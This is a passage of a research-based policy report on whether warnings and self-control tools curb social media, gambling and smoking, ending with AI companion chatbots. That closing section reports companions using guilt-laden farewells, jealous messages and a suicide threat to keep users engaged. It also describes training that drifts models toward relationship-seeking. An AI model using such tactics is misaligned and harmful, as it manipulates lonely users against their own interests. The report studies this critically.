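Christopher Newman and Emma Galvan studied how TikTok's break prompts and daily time limits affected people's use of the app. The University of Mississippi's *Efforts to Reduce TikTok Screen Time Often Increase Usage* reports that users who were less skeptical of advertising opened TikTok more often and stayed longer when they received these prompts. More skeptical users largely ignored the prompts, and their use did not change significantly.

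Newman and Galvan attribute the increase to trust. TikTok's offer to help people use it less made it seem more authentic to users who believe what companies say, and they responded by using it more. Reactance does not explain the increase, because these users liked the message.

The explanation is plausible, but researchers can't randomly assign people to be trusting, and the less skeptical users may also have been younger or already fonder of TikTok. Most of the participants were college students who spent six or seven hours a day on social media, so the result may not hold for light users. The result also concerns only some users, although the title of the university's announcement suggests that the reminders often backfire.

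If trust is the reason, it matters who users think the warning comes from. Minnesota's current label begins with a statement that the state requires it, so users have little reason to credit the platform. Martínez suggests that Colorado encourage companies to provide warnings voluntarily, which would burden their speech less than a mandate but would also recreate the conditions under which Newman and Galvan found that reminders increased use.

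People who distrust the government may dismiss or resent a warning label from the state. A trial could show people the same message from the platform, a state and a doctors' group, and record how long they stayed on the platform.

### When a limit becomes a budget

The psychologist Jacqueline Nesi, in *Are screen time limits backfiring?*, describes ten experiments by Silverman, Srna and Etkin (2023) that cast doubt on whether time limits are more promising than reminders, even though users choose the limits themselves. In one experiment, nearly 300 adults used TikTok for two days, then set a daily limit with the app's own tool and used the app for two more days. They could ignore the message that appeared when they reached the limit. Only those who chose the lowest option, 40 minutes a day, benefited.

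The other experiments, with more than 3,000 adults in all, were shorter but better controlled. Participants had five or six minutes to divide between something enjoyable, such as browsing Pinterest, and typing out dull text for pay. Those who set a limit on the enjoyable activity usually spent at least as long on it as those who didn't, and often longer, even though this cost them money.

The researchers think a limit works like a budget. Someone who normally watches TikTok for 35 minutes a day and sets a limit of an hour may feel, after 35 minutes, that she has 25 minutes left to enjoy. Participants with limits did feel freer to use the time they had allowed themselves, which partly explained the increase. In a final experiment, the researchers randomly assigned people to choose a high limit, a low limit or none. Those with a low limit spent less time on the enjoyable activity than those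 with none.

People were also bad at noticing these effects. In one experiment, 51% of participants thought their limit had reduced the time they spent, and only 8% correctly said it had increased it. This makes it hard for users to try several tools and keep the ones that work. Someone whose limit increased her use would probably leave it on and think she had dealt with the problem.

How people behave during a few minutes on Pinterest may not predict how they behave over a month of evenings, and the TikTok experiment had no group without limits. The time limits that Allcott and colleagues tested did reduce use, but they closed the app, and participants had set them with their ideal use in mind. The two sets of results are compatible if a limit helps when it is lower than a person's usual use and hard to ignore.

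TikTok sets a default limit of one hour for users aged 13 to 17, and NetChoice's complaint lists this limit among the tools that companies already provide. An hour is a sensible target for a teenager who would otherwise watch for three, but Nesi points out that it may encourage one who would have watched for half an hour to stay longer.

### Interrupting a scroll

Reminders might do better if they appeared after people had been scrolling for a while. In *Can't Stop*, Meinhardt, Dragic and colleagues (2026) had 104 people install an Android app that tracked how long they scrolled on TikTok, Instagram, Facebook and YouTube Shorts. Over seven days, whenever someone had scrolled for 15 minutes, the app interrupted them in one of three ways, chosen at random. It showed an ordinary pop-up encouraging a break, made the videos gradually harder to see over three and a half minutes, or made the phone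 vibrate more and more.

People stopped scrolling soonest after the pop-up, but those who carried on for a while rated it much less favorably than those who stopped at once, on a measure that included how useful it was and how much they resented it. Ratings of the fading picture dropped less among people who kept scrolling. Meinhardt and colleagues conclude that simple reminders mainly work for people who are already motivated to stop.

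The decline took place within minutes of a pop-up's appearance, so it isn't evidence that pop-ups lose their effect over weeks or months, and a seven-day study could provide little evidence of that anyway. The study also can't show how much scrolling the pop-up prevented, because every long session led to one of the three interruptions, leaving no uninterrupted sessions for comparison. Because the pop-up suggested a break rather than explaining a danger, its success is better evidence that good timing helps than that information does.

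The pop-up's advantage over the subtler interruptions was largest among the most impulsive participants, while the type of interruption mattered little for people who weren't impulsive. Impulsive people are more prone to problematic use, so a plain instruction may help some of those who need it most. In the British gambling trial, by contrast, messages increased protective intentions only among people without signs of a problem.

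Reminders may be less effective late at night. Meinhardt and colleagues cite their own earlier study, in which sleepy users were more likely to accept an interruption but less likely to act on it. Someone who sees a message at eleven o'clock telling her to go to bed might agree with it and still watch another video.

#### Bored, annoyed or reassured

A reminder can fail because people stop noticing it, find it annoying or feel reassured by it, and each problem needs a different remedy.

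A reminder's effect should shrink toward zero over time as it wears out. Minnesota's label seems especially prone to this because users see the same sentence at every login and must tap to get past it. A tap repeated hundreds of times a month soon becomes automatic. Changing the wording might slow the wear-out, although rotating two sets of cigarette warnings did not clearly help. Showing the label less often, and only after a long session, would also keep it more novel.

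Reminders could be worse than nothing if they provoke reactance. In earlier research that Meinhardt and colleagues review, users dismissed timers, turned off reminders and stopped using blockers because they felt too tightly controlled. Users cannot turn off Minnesota's label, so they keep seeing it, but it may also irritate them more. NetChoice's lawyers argue that the law is designed to "block, burden, and browbeat" users, and some users might well feel that way about having to acknowledge a danger before they can see a friend's photographs. Making a message easy to dismiss should reduce the irritation, but people may then dismiss it without reading it.

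Misplaced trust is harder to detect than either, because users would tell a company in a survey that they liked the reminder. The company would find the problem only by measuring their actual use.

A very large trial could show how much these effects matter. Hickman, Hoong and Tang (2022) registered one, *Self-control and Uninstallment*, with a planned 10 million users of a Chinese video platform. After 20, 60 or 120 minutes of use in a day, some users would see a screen asking them to set either a break reminder or a bedtime alarm. They planned to compare these users' viewing time with a control group's, and to survey some of them on how much they wanted and expected to watch. The registry entry gives no results.

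They also planned to track how many people uninstalled the app, and to ask whether the users the company would most want to remind are those who would benefit most. The two groups could easily differ. Six million participants were to be people who had deleted the app and reinstalled it within the previous six months. If an alarm persuades one of them to keep the app and watch a little less each day, the company retains a user it might have lost, and she may watch more over the year than if she had deleted it for good.

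### The 2026 verdicts as a warning

News about the companies can reach people who have never seen a label. On March 25, 2026, the jury in *K.G.M. v. Meta* found Meta and Google responsible for the depression and anxiety of a woman who became addicted to their platforms as a child, and awarded $6 million, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office. A day earlier, another jury imposed a $375 million penalty on Meta for misleading the public about the safety of its platforms.

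The state's brief also describes a 2019 Meta study, Project Mercury, that came to light in court filings. People who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Meta ended the project, although one employee warned that this would look like tobacco companies keeping their research to themselves.

The verdict in *K.G.M.* is a finding about what the apps did to one woman, so it can't show whether people who heard about it used the apps less. Measuring that would require several months of phone logs from before and after March 25. Cigarette shipments had largely recovered within about two months of the Surgeon General's 1964 report, so researchers who stopped collecting data on social media use in April could mistake a temporary drop for a lasting one.

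A fair comparison group would also be hard to find. People who followed the trial closely may already have been worried about their use, just as smokers who were thinking about quitting may have paid more attention to the statements cigarette companies were forced to make. Comparing countries would help only if the news stayed mostly in the United States, and it probably didn't.

The verdict could also protect users without changing their beliefs. If Meta or Google removed some of the features at issue to avoid paying further damages, people might scroll less without having heard of the case. A fall in use after such a redesign would not show that awareness protects users.

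## Blockers, delays and self-exclusion

If a warning appears at eleven at night, the woman with the video app has to decide when she is worst at deciding. She could instead decide at lunch, by setting the app to open slowly that evening or not at all. Economists use the term "commitment device" for a restriction people place on their own later choices. Friction is milder, a small delay or extra step before use that leaves the choice open.

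These tools differ in how much self-control they require when the user is tempted. A usage display, such as a weekly screen-time report, only shows how long the user has spent. A reflection prompt asks why they are opening the app, and a delay makes them wait before it opens. With a planned limit, the user sets how long they will stay and gets a reminder when the time is up. A block closes the app, though the user can usually lift it. A binding exclusion, like those that casinos and gambling sites offer, stays in force until it expires, even if the user changes their mind.

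Researchers have mostly studied the weaker of these tools. Of the 32 studies reviewed in *Digital Behavior Change Interventions for Digital Overuse*, ten used some form of self-monitoring, five used friction and four blocked or removed something. Self-monitoring corrects people's estimates of their own use, which are often too low, but doesn't make stopping easier. When two Danish gambling operators showed customers their time and losses every hour, betting did not clearly fall.

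### Six seconds

In *Disrupting Social Media Habits* (2025), the Danish Competition and Consumer Authority, which was also behind those gambling trials, compared three of the tools on teenagers' phones. The 269 participants, aged 13 to 17, linked the social media apps on their iPhones to a self-help app called one sec. For two weeks, one sec only logged their use, which averaged 3 hours and 19 minutes a day. For the next four weeks, it also interrupted them in one of three ways, which the researchers assigned at random.

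At every fifth opening, the reflection group had to say why they wanted to use the app and how they were feeling. The planning group had to say at every opening how long they meant to stay, on a slider from one to 45 minutes. When that time ran out, they could either stop or do a small chore, such as tracing a pattern on the screen, to set a new limit. The waiting group had to sit through a six-second breathing animation at every opening before choosing whether to continue. All three groups could back out instead of opening the app.

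| Group | Change in daily use, simple average | Change after statistical adjustment | Adjusted change relative to the reflection group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection | −13.5% | −7% (not significant) | – |
| Planning | −36.8% | −30.8% | −26% |
| Waiting | −41.3% | −36.1% | −31% |

The Authority's headline figures are the 36% and 31% reductions in the middle column. For someone who spends three hours a day on social media, either reduction amounts to about an hour a day. The reductions appeared immediately and did not fade over the four weeks. The gap between participants' last use at night and their first the next morning also grew, by about 15 minutes in the waiting group and 16 in the planning group. Participants were no less satisfied with social media than before.

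Every group received an intervention, however, so nobody knows how much these teenagers would have used their phones without one. The experiment ran from September to December, and use might have declined anyway as the school term went on. The headline figures compare each group with its own first two weeks, so they include any such decline. The last column, calculated from the coefficients of the Authority's model, removes it by comparing the groups with each other, and shows somewhat smaller effects. If the reflection questions had a small effect of their own, the figures in the last column are too low, and the true effects lie between the two columns. An effect of a quarter or more from a slider or a six-second wait is still far larger than any effect of the gambling slogans or cigarette warnings.

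*Disrupting Digital Habits Among Danish Adolescence*, a later preprint about the same 269 participants, reports reductions of 38.0% for waiting and 33.8% for planning. Its abstract does not explain why these figures differ from the Authority's. The most likely reason is a different adjustment of the same data, because both figures fall between the Authority's simple averages and its adjusted ones. The difference is too small to affect any conclusion.

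#### Was reflection given a fair test?

The reflection group saw their questions at only a fifth of openings, while the other two groups were interrupted every time, so the results don't show that slowing people down works better than making them think. If the adjusted 7% fall was real, and if it would have grown in proportion to how often the questions appeared, questions at every opening could have had as large an effect as the delay.

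Comparing what people did each time they saw a prompt is fairer. Participants backed out of 13.8% of openings when they faced the reflection questions, 22.6% when they had to plan and 27.6% when they had to wait. By that measure, a reflection prompt was about half as effective as a delay.

Another experiment suggests that reflection can help more if it continues after the app opens. Lyngs, Lukoff and colleagues (2020), in *'I Just Want to Hack Myself to Not Get Distracted'*, assigned 58 Oxford students to one of three versions of Facebook on their laptops. The first asked students at each visit what they had come to do, then reminded them of their answer every few minutes with a banner that slowly covered the screen until they pressed snooze. The second removed the newsfeed, and the third only changed the background to white. Students with the reminders spent less time on the site, making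 fewer and shorter visits. Many found the reminders annoying, and the banner also added friction, so the benefit may not have come from reflection alone.

The Danish waiting group also received more than a delay. After the animation, the screen showed them how many times they had opened the app in the past 24 hours, according to the Danish Competition and Consumer Authority's technical appendix. The effect could therefore come from the wait, the count, or the explicit choice to go back. In its summary, the authority says that use drops when small pauses make young people aware of their screen time. Some participants said much the same, including one who noticed how often they opened the apps out of boredom.

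#### The message, the wait and the way out

*Directing smartphone use through the self-nudge app one sec* (2023), an earlier study by the app's makers, tried to separate the effects of these features. It followed 280 users for six weeks. Their version of the app combined a message encouraging them to think, a short wait, and a button to close the app they had been about to open. Users backed out of 36% of their attempts to open an app. By the sixth week they were also making 37% fewer attempts than in the first, and the two changes together cut actual openings by 57%.

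Because that field study tested all three features at once, the researchers ran a separate online experiment in which 500 people chose whether to watch viral video clips. The button for backing out reduced watching the most. The delay also reduced it, but the message had no effect. This is the most direct evidence against the Authority's explanation, although choosing clips in an experiment is very different from picking up a phone in bed. One of the researchers, Frederik Riedel, developed the app and had an interest in showing that it worked, but the finding that one of its three features was useless went against that interest.

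The option to close an app may matter so much because people often open it without having decided to. Once they have tapped the icon, continuing takes no effort and stopping takes some. A screen with a button for each makes them equally easy, which changes the user's situation more than their knowledge.

#### Fewer visits, longer visits

A delay before an app opens has the same weakness as Minnesota's warning label, because nothing interrupts a person again once she is in the app. In the Danish experiment, the waiting group had 59% fewer sessions, but their sessions lasted 40% longer on average. Some of that increase would be expected if people gave up their shortest and most pointless visits. Still, a delay suits someone who checks her phone 80 times a day better than someone who checks it once and stays for two hours.

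The planning prompt appeared again when participants' chosen time ran out. They stopped at 43.5% of these second prompts, compared with about 22.5% of the prompts at the start. They rarely reached a second prompt, because on average they used only 27% of the time they had allowed themselves. This seems inconsistent with the idea that people use up whatever time a limit allows, although the slider's one-minute starting point may have encouraged short plans.

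The two tools also suited different people. Planning cut use by 38% among participants with high scores for social media addiction and by 23% among those with low scores. It also helped people with little self-control more than people with a lot, while waiting worked slightly better for those with good self-control. People who find it hard to stop may need help in the middle of a session, which a delay at the start doesn't provide.

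Ruiz, Molina León and Heuer (2024) tested friction inside the feed in *Design Frictions on Social Media*. Half of their 30 students had to react to each post, or mark it as uninteresting, before they could see the next. These students remembered the posts much better than those who could scroll freely, and they took 8.7 minutes rather than 3.3 to get through the same 30 posts. Slower scrolling is only a benefit if people then see fewer posts, which the experiment did not test. More than half of the students who had to react found it frustrating, and only three out of 15 wanted other apps to work this way. A company that added such a step voluntarily could expect to lose users to a rival that had not.

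### Removing the tool

The Danish teenagers received a gift card worth about €54 for finishing the study, and 92% of them were still active at the end. People who download a self-control app on their own get no such reward, and they can delete it whenever it gets in their way.

Most studies are too short to show how often this happens. *Achieving Digital Wellbeing Through Digital Self-Control Tools* (Monge Roffarello and De Russis, 2023) combined the research on timers, blockers and similar tools and found that they reduce time spent on distracting apps and sites by a small to medium amount. The typical study had 36 participants, mostly students or office workers, and lasted a few weeks. Few had a control group, and fewer checked on participants afterwards. The average effect therefore probably overstates what a tool would do for ordinary users over a year.

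Some of the largest studies in their review concern HabitLab, a browser extension that applies different interventions to websites its users want to visit less. Its users installed it for their own reasons, so their behavior is more realistic than that of paid volunteers. Kovacs and colleagues (2018) found that a single intervention lost its effect as users learned to ignore it. Rotating several kept the effect stronger but made more people uninstall the extension. Explaining the rotation when it happened cut that loss of users by half.

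Users who kept HabitLab often weakened it. *Not Now, Ask Later* (Kovacs et al., 2021) examined the records of more than 8,000 users and found that people tended to start with demanding interventions and then switch to easier and easier ones. When the extension offered to remember the easier setting, many declined and asked it to check with them again at the next visit, apparently expecting to return to the harder one soon. At the next visit they chose the easy one again. These users had enough insight to install the tool, but they still showed the naivete that O'Donoghue and Rabin describe.

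A tool can also reduce use without making people feel more in control. *Effects of an intervention targeting social media app use on well‐being outcomes* describes a randomized trial of Wellspent, an app that fills the screen with a suggestion to stop once users reach a limit they have set. Over three weeks, users spent less time on the apps they found most troublesome, but they were no more confident that they could regulate themselves. Similarly, the Danish planning group cut their use by almost a third but reported as much overuse at the end as at the start. People who judge a tool by how it makes them feel about their self-control may delete one that is reducing their use.

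#### Does the time go elsewhere?

The time that people save on one app may move to another. Participants in Allcott and colleagues' experiment spent about half of the time they saved on other apps on the same phone. The Danish researchers could not measure this because their logs covered only the apps that participants had linked to one sec. They also could not check whether anyone had left an app out, and they did not track laptops or games.

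In a 2019 study, Kovacs and colleagues varied how often HabitLab intervened on a given site and found that people who faced more interventions there did not spend more time on other sites or shift from their computers to their phones. Whether people substitute may depend on what they want. Someone bored on a bus will find another app, but someone who opened a website out of habit while working may just go back to work. Few people are so dependent on a feed that they would seek out something dangerous to replace it, as some people did when they moved from OxyContin to heroin.

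### Switching off the mobile internet

Blocking all mobile internet leaves less room for substitution, at least on the phone. In *Blocking mobile internet on smartphones improves sustained attention*, Castelo, Kushlev and colleagues (2025) ran a month-long randomized trial in which 467 people agreed to install an app that cut off mobile internet for two weeks. They could still call, text and go online from a computer. One group started the block immediately and the other two weeks later, so the second group served as a comparison for the first two weeks.

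Average screen time in the first group fell from 314 minutes a day to 161 during the block, according to iPhone screenshots that participants sent to Castelo and colleagues. Two weeks after the block ended, it had risen to 265 minutes, so about a third of the reduction remained. People's mental health, well-being and ability to sustain attention improved during the block. The time limits that Allcott and colleagues tested had no clear effect on mood, so a near-total break may have benefits that a modest cut does not.

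Only about a quarter of the participants kept the block on for at least 10 of the 14 days, although all of them had volunteered for a study of smartphone use and the researchers could see from the app whether it was on. Those who did had better mental health and attention than the others before the trial began, according to Pamela Ferdinand's summary of the research, so a strict block may be easiest to keep for those who need it least. The researchers suggest that blocking the internet only at certain times of day might work better. For the woman with the video app, a block from half past ten until morning would cover the hours she regrets and still let her use maps and train tickets during the day.

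### Gambling: limits, blocks and bans

Gamblers can get firmer restrictions, because a gambling company knows who its customers are and can refuse to serve them. The mildest is a deposit limit, a cap the customer sets on how much she can pay into her account in a day, week or month.

Ivanova, Magnusson and Carlbring (2019) tested whether prompting people to set a deposit limit reduces their gambling losses. They randomly assigned 4,328 new customers of a Nordic gambling site to receive a prompt when they registered, just before or after their first deposit, or not at all, and followed their accounts for 90 days. Many more people set a limit when prompted, but the groups lost about the same amount. Customers could set a limit so high that it didn't restrict their usual deposits, and they could raise it later. Those who raised or removed their limits lost more than those who kept them unchanged.

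Self-exclusion is the most binding of these tools. A gambler signs an agreement that bars her from a casino, or from every licensed operator in a country, and she can't cancel it on impulse. In Britain, gamblers can use the GAMSTOP register to ban themselves from all licensed gambling websites for six months, one year or five years.

Many people get around these bans. Ladouceur and colleagues (2000) surveyed 220 people who were excluding themselves from a casino in Quebec. About a quarter had done so before. Of that group, 36% had gone back to the casino during the earlier ban, typically six times, half had gambled on something else, and 30% had stopped gambling completely. These figures probably overstate how often bans fail, since people for whom one ban was enough had no reason to sign up for a second.

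Nelson and colleagues (2010) interviewed 113 people four to ten years after they had signed up for Missouri's lifetime self-exclusion ban. Most were gambling less and had fewer problems. Yet half of those who had tried to enter a Missouri casino had succeeded, so the researchers attributed the improvement more to the act of signing than to casinos' enforcement of the ban. The study had no comparison group, and people usually sign when their problems are worst, so some would have improved without a ban.

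Signing up to a national online self-exclusion register blocks a gambler from every licensed site, so they can't switch from one to another, but it doesn't block unlicensed sites. Sweden introduced such a register in 2019. In a 2020 survey by Håkansson and Widinghoff, 38% of the online gamblers who had used it said they had gambled during their exclusion, most often at online casinos. The sample of excluded gamblers was small, but 38% is a large share for a ban that covers a country's whole legal market.

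Blocking software such as Gamban is meant to fill this gap. It stops a phone or computer from opening gambling sites, licensed or not. But gamblers have to install it on every device they own, and it can't stop them from borrowing someone else's, so it works best together with a self-exclusion register and the blocks on gambling payments that some banks offer. Each additional barrier delays the bet, which gives the urge more time to pass.

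A ban can help even if some people get around it. Someone who has to find an unlicensed site, open an account and move money to it has several chances to stop, and she will gamble less often than if the casino were one tap away. But people who do gamble on unlicensed sites may be worse off, because those sites have no duty to check on them or pay out their winnings.

### Betting against oneself

Smokers can't be excluded from every shop that sells cigarettes, but they can put up money that they lose if they smoke. In *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*, Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010) tested such a contract with a bank on the Philippine island of Mindanao. Bank employees approached smokers in the street and offered some of them, chosen at random, an account called CARES. Clients paid in at least 50 pesos, about a dollar, and the bank encouraged them to add each week what they would otherwise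 have spent on cigarettes. They could not withdraw any money for six months, and then they took a urine test for nicotine. If they passed, they got their money back without interest. If they failed or didn't turn up, the bank gave it all to charity.

Of the smokers offered the account, 11% accepted. They deposited an average of 550 pesos, about a fifth of a month's income. At six months, smokers who had been offered the account, including those who refused it, were about 3 percentage points more likely to pass the test than smokers who had not been offered it.

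A smoker knew the date of that test weeks ahead and could have passed it by abstaining for a few days. So the researchers tested people again at twelve months, with a day or two's notice and no money at stake. There was still a gap of 3.4 to 5.7 percentage points, depending on how they counted people who refused or could not be found, compared with a quit rate of roughly 9% to 15% in the comparison group. This result is unusual because the effects of most other interventions in this report either faded or were not measured after the intervention ended.

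The larger estimate is hard to believe. If only the 11% who signed could benefit, a gain of 3.4 points across the whole group means that signing raised their chance of quitting by about 31 points, and a gain of 5.7 points means about 52. But only 34% of signers had passed the test at six months. The smaller estimate is barely consistent with that result, and only if hardly any signers would have quit on their own. The larger one would require many signers to have quit after losing their deposits. Two of the researchers had ties to stickK, a company that sells commitment contracts online, and Karlan was its president.

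Bank employees also visited most clients every week to collect deposits. J-PAL, a network of researchers who run trials of antipoverty programs, notes that nobody knows how much of the contract's effect came from the money and how much from the visits. Having to face a collector each week might be a strong reason not to smoke.

A second group of smokers in the same trial received wallet-sized cards with frightening pictures, based on Canadian cigarette packs. More than 99% accepted them. A year later, fewer than half remembered the cards and knew where they were, about 5% still used them to manage cravings, and the cards had not increased quitting. Few smokers accepted the contract, but it helped more people than the cards did. The cards were a weaker test of picture warnings than pictures on the pack would be, because smokers could leave the cards in a drawer.

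### Who wants to be restrained

Two thirds of the smokers who signed the CARES contract lost their money. Giné and colleagues regard this as partial naivete, meaning that the signers knew they needed a restraint but didn't foresee that this one would be too weak. They also point out that some signers may have seen the contract as a gamble worth taking. Those who failed had deposited less than those who succeeded, perhaps because they partly expected to fail.

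Such tools depend on awareness mainly because people sign up only if they expect to break their own resolutions, which a completely naive smoker does not. This narrow kind of awareness seems to come mostly from having broken several resolutions already. Gamblers who exclude themselves usually have serious problems by then, so a warning label that made them expect trouble sooner would help more than one that described the trouble in greater detail.

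But low take-up is not always a sign of poor insight. In a trial by Halpern and colleagues (2015), employees of an American pharmacy company and their friends and relatives could join programs that paid them for quitting smoking. Of those offered only rewards, 90% accepted, compared with 14% of those who also had to deposit $150 of their own money. Some of those who refused must have doubted that they would succeed and preferred not to risk the money, which is a clear-sighted reason. The deposit produced more quitting among people who would have accepted either program, but the rewards produced more among everyone who received an offer, because far more people accepted them.

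Bringing a tool to people can also make up for a lack of foresight. Hardly anyone in Allcott and colleagues' experiment had been using a limit-setting tool, but most participants who received one chose to set a limit after the researchers walked them through it. They had a mild wish to use their phones less, and the researchers removed the small effort of acting on it. The survey is unlikely to have given many of them more insight into their own behaviour. The Danish teenagers likewise did not have to find one sec themselves.

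Offering a tool to everyone brings in less determined people, and the tool may then achieve little. In the gambling trial, prompts led many more new customers to set a deposit limit, but customers who saw a prompt lost about as much as those who did not. A tool for reluctant users has to have some effect at its default setting. The six-second wait does, because users don't have to choose a sensible limit or predict how tempted they will be.

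Governments can also impose limits that users haven't chosen. Savanta's *Social Media Intervention Research 2026* (2026), a study for the British government, placed each participant, aged 13 to 17, under one of three restrictions, including a cap of 15 minutes of social media a day. Such a cap protects even teenagers who have never noticed that they have a problem. But those teenagers also have good reason to look for a way around it, whereas someone who evades a blocker she installed herself had at least agreed with the limit.

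## What AI companion users know, and how attachment grows anyway

An AI companion is a chatbot that people use for friendship, romance or emotional support. Its users know from the start that they are talking to a computer program. Smokers and gamblers have no equivalent knowledge. If awareness protects people from companions, we would expect this knowledge to limit attachment, because users can tell themselves that the affection in the messages is simulated.

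Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,028 British adults for *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. In the previous year, 33% had turned to AI for companionship, social contact or emotional support, and 4% did so every day. Most of these users turned to general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, so some may never have set out to find a companion.

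### How a chatbot comes to encourage attachment

Developers commonly refine a language model by asking people which of its replies they prefer, then training it to write more replies like those. Kirk and colleagues point out that people state these preferences in single conversations. A warm, flattering reply does well on first reading, but nobody asks the same person a month later whether it helped. This training could make users more attached to a chatbot without anyone intending it.

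The researchers also used a language model to score 100 AI models released between 2023 and 2025 for "relationship-seeking" behavior, such as expressing emotion, claiming human experiences and showing a personal interest in the user. Scores rose by almost a point a year on a ten-point scale.

Companies that run companion apps have a financial reason to want long conversations. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) note in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* that many of these apps earn money from advertising, subscriptions or in-app purchases, all of which benefit from heavier use.

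For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who had begun a romance with a chatbot as young adults, 13 of whom also shared excerpts from their chats. The chatbots usually ended their replies with a question, so conversations had no natural end, much as infinite scroll removes the bottom of a feed. Memory made the attention feel personal. One woman felt that her companion cared about her because it brought up small details she had mentioned days earlier. Some companions also sent unprompted messages. A woman visiting her boyfriend's city got notifications asking where she was and why she was with someone else.

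Other messages presented the companion as needing care. When one man wrote that he was tired of studying, his companion's reply raised the possibility that he would stop talking to it once his life improved, and he immediately asked what the matter was. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) argues that companions differ from most other things people get attached to because people both turn to them for comfort and feel a duty to look after them. Users may therefore keep talking to a companion for fear of hurting it, a motive that slot machine players don't have.

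Such scenes can be profitable. One participant's companion would angrily block her during arguments, and she used up her free daily messages winning him back, then had to pay for more. Chen and Hiniker describe companions as designed to hold on to their users, but chat logs can't show what a company intended. A model could also learn jealous behavior from the many jealous lovers in human writing, and users create some of the characters themselves. The most possessive companion in the study was a user's version of a character from a book.

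### Pleas at parting

People often say goodbye to a companion before they close the app, which gives the company a chance to respond just as they are leaving. De Freitas and colleagues found farewells in 23% of conversations with Cleverbot, an older chatbot, and in about 12% of those in two other collections. In very long conversations, the share could exceed half.

They then tested how six popular companion apps responded to 1,200 farewells. GPT-4o played the user and exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion before saying goodbye. In 37% of cases, the reply used one of six manipulative tactics. These tactics included making the user feel guilty for leaving so soon, hinting at something the user was about to miss, such as a new selfie, and describing the companion physically holding the user back. The replies came after only a few minutes of chat, so they did not depend on a long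 relationship.

The researchers ran experiments in which 3,300 American adults chatted with a companion and received such replies when they said goodbye. The tactics increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. That is the largest effect, and presumably a multiple of a small number, since people usually do little after saying goodbye. Some stayed out of curiosity, and others kept responding even though the pressure made them angry. Enjoyment did not explain why they stayed.

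In the last experiment, the tactics also made people feel manipulated and more inclined to give up the app, especially when the language was needy or coercive. Recognizing manipulation may therefore do little to end the current conversation but still make users less likely to return later. The evidence that they would be less likely to return is only what participants said they would do, and those participants had no history with the companion.

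Two of Chen and Hiniker's participants did have a history with a companion. One had decided to delete her app after an exam, but the farewell conversation made her doubt the decision. The other tried to leave the possessive companion, and it sent her a message threatening suicide. She knew the companion was not a real person, but the threat frightened her, and she is now afraid to try another AI relationship.

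Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) report in *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* that Character.AI showed a standard message to people who tried to delete their accounts. It warned them that they would lose "the love that we shared". One user found the message manipulative and thought the company knew that its app was addictive. Because the message was part of the app's deletion screen, it is better evidence of the company's intent than anything a chatbot improvised.

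### Knowing that it isn't real

Many users see no contradiction between knowing what a companion is and loving it. *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* (2026) credits Smith, Bradbury and Karney with the term "dual consciousness" for knowing that a chatbot can't truly care but still feeling connected to it. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025), an analysis of a Reddit community, quotes a user who wrote, "I know he's not 'real' but I still love him."

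This need not be irrational, any more than crying at a film is. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants felt lonely while traveling and sent her companion a photo of the place. The companion recommended a nearby restaurant and claimed to have eaten there on a business trip. She already knew the story was invented, so telling her would have added nothing, but for that moment she no longer felt lonely.

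Knowing a company's motives doesn't necessarily help either. The same woman suspected that unprompted messages were partly the platform's way of getting her to chat, yet she came to feel that her companion needed her to keep it company. The eighth-grade boys who read an exposé of the junk food industry could defy the companies by refusing a snack, but someone who loves a companion may take its side against the company. When OpenAI replaced its GPT-4o model, users campaigned to get it back. *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* cites an analysis of 1,482 posts from that campaign, in which people mourned the old model's personality even though the new one was more capable.

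The knowledge can also weaken when a person most wants comfort. *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026), which seems to draw on the same interviews as Chen and Hiniker's study, quotes a man who starts to see his companion as a real person when he is depressed. Like the woman with the video app at lunch, he knows better when he describes it afterwards.

A chatbot may not need an elaborate personality to become a companion. Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Companionship Develops*, had 110 people who already used AI companions talk to a plain research chatbot once a week for four weeks. From the third week, they saw it much as they saw their own companions. They may have carried over habits from those relationships, or settled into giving the same answers to the same questionnaire, so this is weak evidence about people who have never used an AI companion.

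### A four-week trial of warmer and colder chatbots

Interviews can't show whether a warm chatbot causes attachment, since lonely people may seek out the warmest ones. Kirk and colleagues addressed this by randomly assigning the 2,028 adults they had surveyed to five versions of the same model, Llama 3.1. They first identified a pattern in the model's internal calculations, called a steering vector, that distinguishes relationship-seeking replies from reserved ones. They could then add or subtract it in a chosen amount, λ:

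adjusted calculation = original calculation + λ × steering vector

The researchers set λ to −1, −0.5, 0, +0.5 or +1. The chatbot was cold and formal at −1, behaved as usual at 0, and was most personal and emotional at +1. Setting λ gave the researchers more control than instructing a model to be friendly, because a participant could have asked an instructed model to behave differently.

Participants talked to their chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks in spring 2025. The researchers also randomly assigned them to discuss either personal and emotional topics or British policy, and gave half of the chatbots a memory of earlier conversations. Of the 1,996 people who had at least one conversation, 91% stayed to the end. The table compares the two relationship-seeking settings with the two relationship-avoiding ones, on scales from 0 to 100.

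| Measure | Average difference with relationship-seeking AI | Change over the month |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the AI was | +7.4 | Advantage fell from 11 points to 4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (no clear difference) | Difference stayed about the same |
| Feeling connected and understood | +10.3 | Fell in all groups, faster with relationship-seeking AI |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 | Rose in all groups, faster with relationship-seeking AI |
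| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 | Compared at the end, allowing for earlier intentions |

By the twentieth session, the friendlier chatbots had lost 62% of their advantage in how engaging people found them. Slightly more than half of this loss came from people warming to the reserved versions, and the rest from people tiring of the friendly ones. Meanwhile, participants grew sadder about the conversations ending, which the researchers call separation distress. Most of that increase came in the last week, when people were about to lose access.

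Attachment peaked at a warmth setting of +0.5, and people found the most effusive version less appealing. The researchers estimated that the typical model released in 2025 had a warmth of about +0.3, close to that peak.

#### Wanting it more and liking it less

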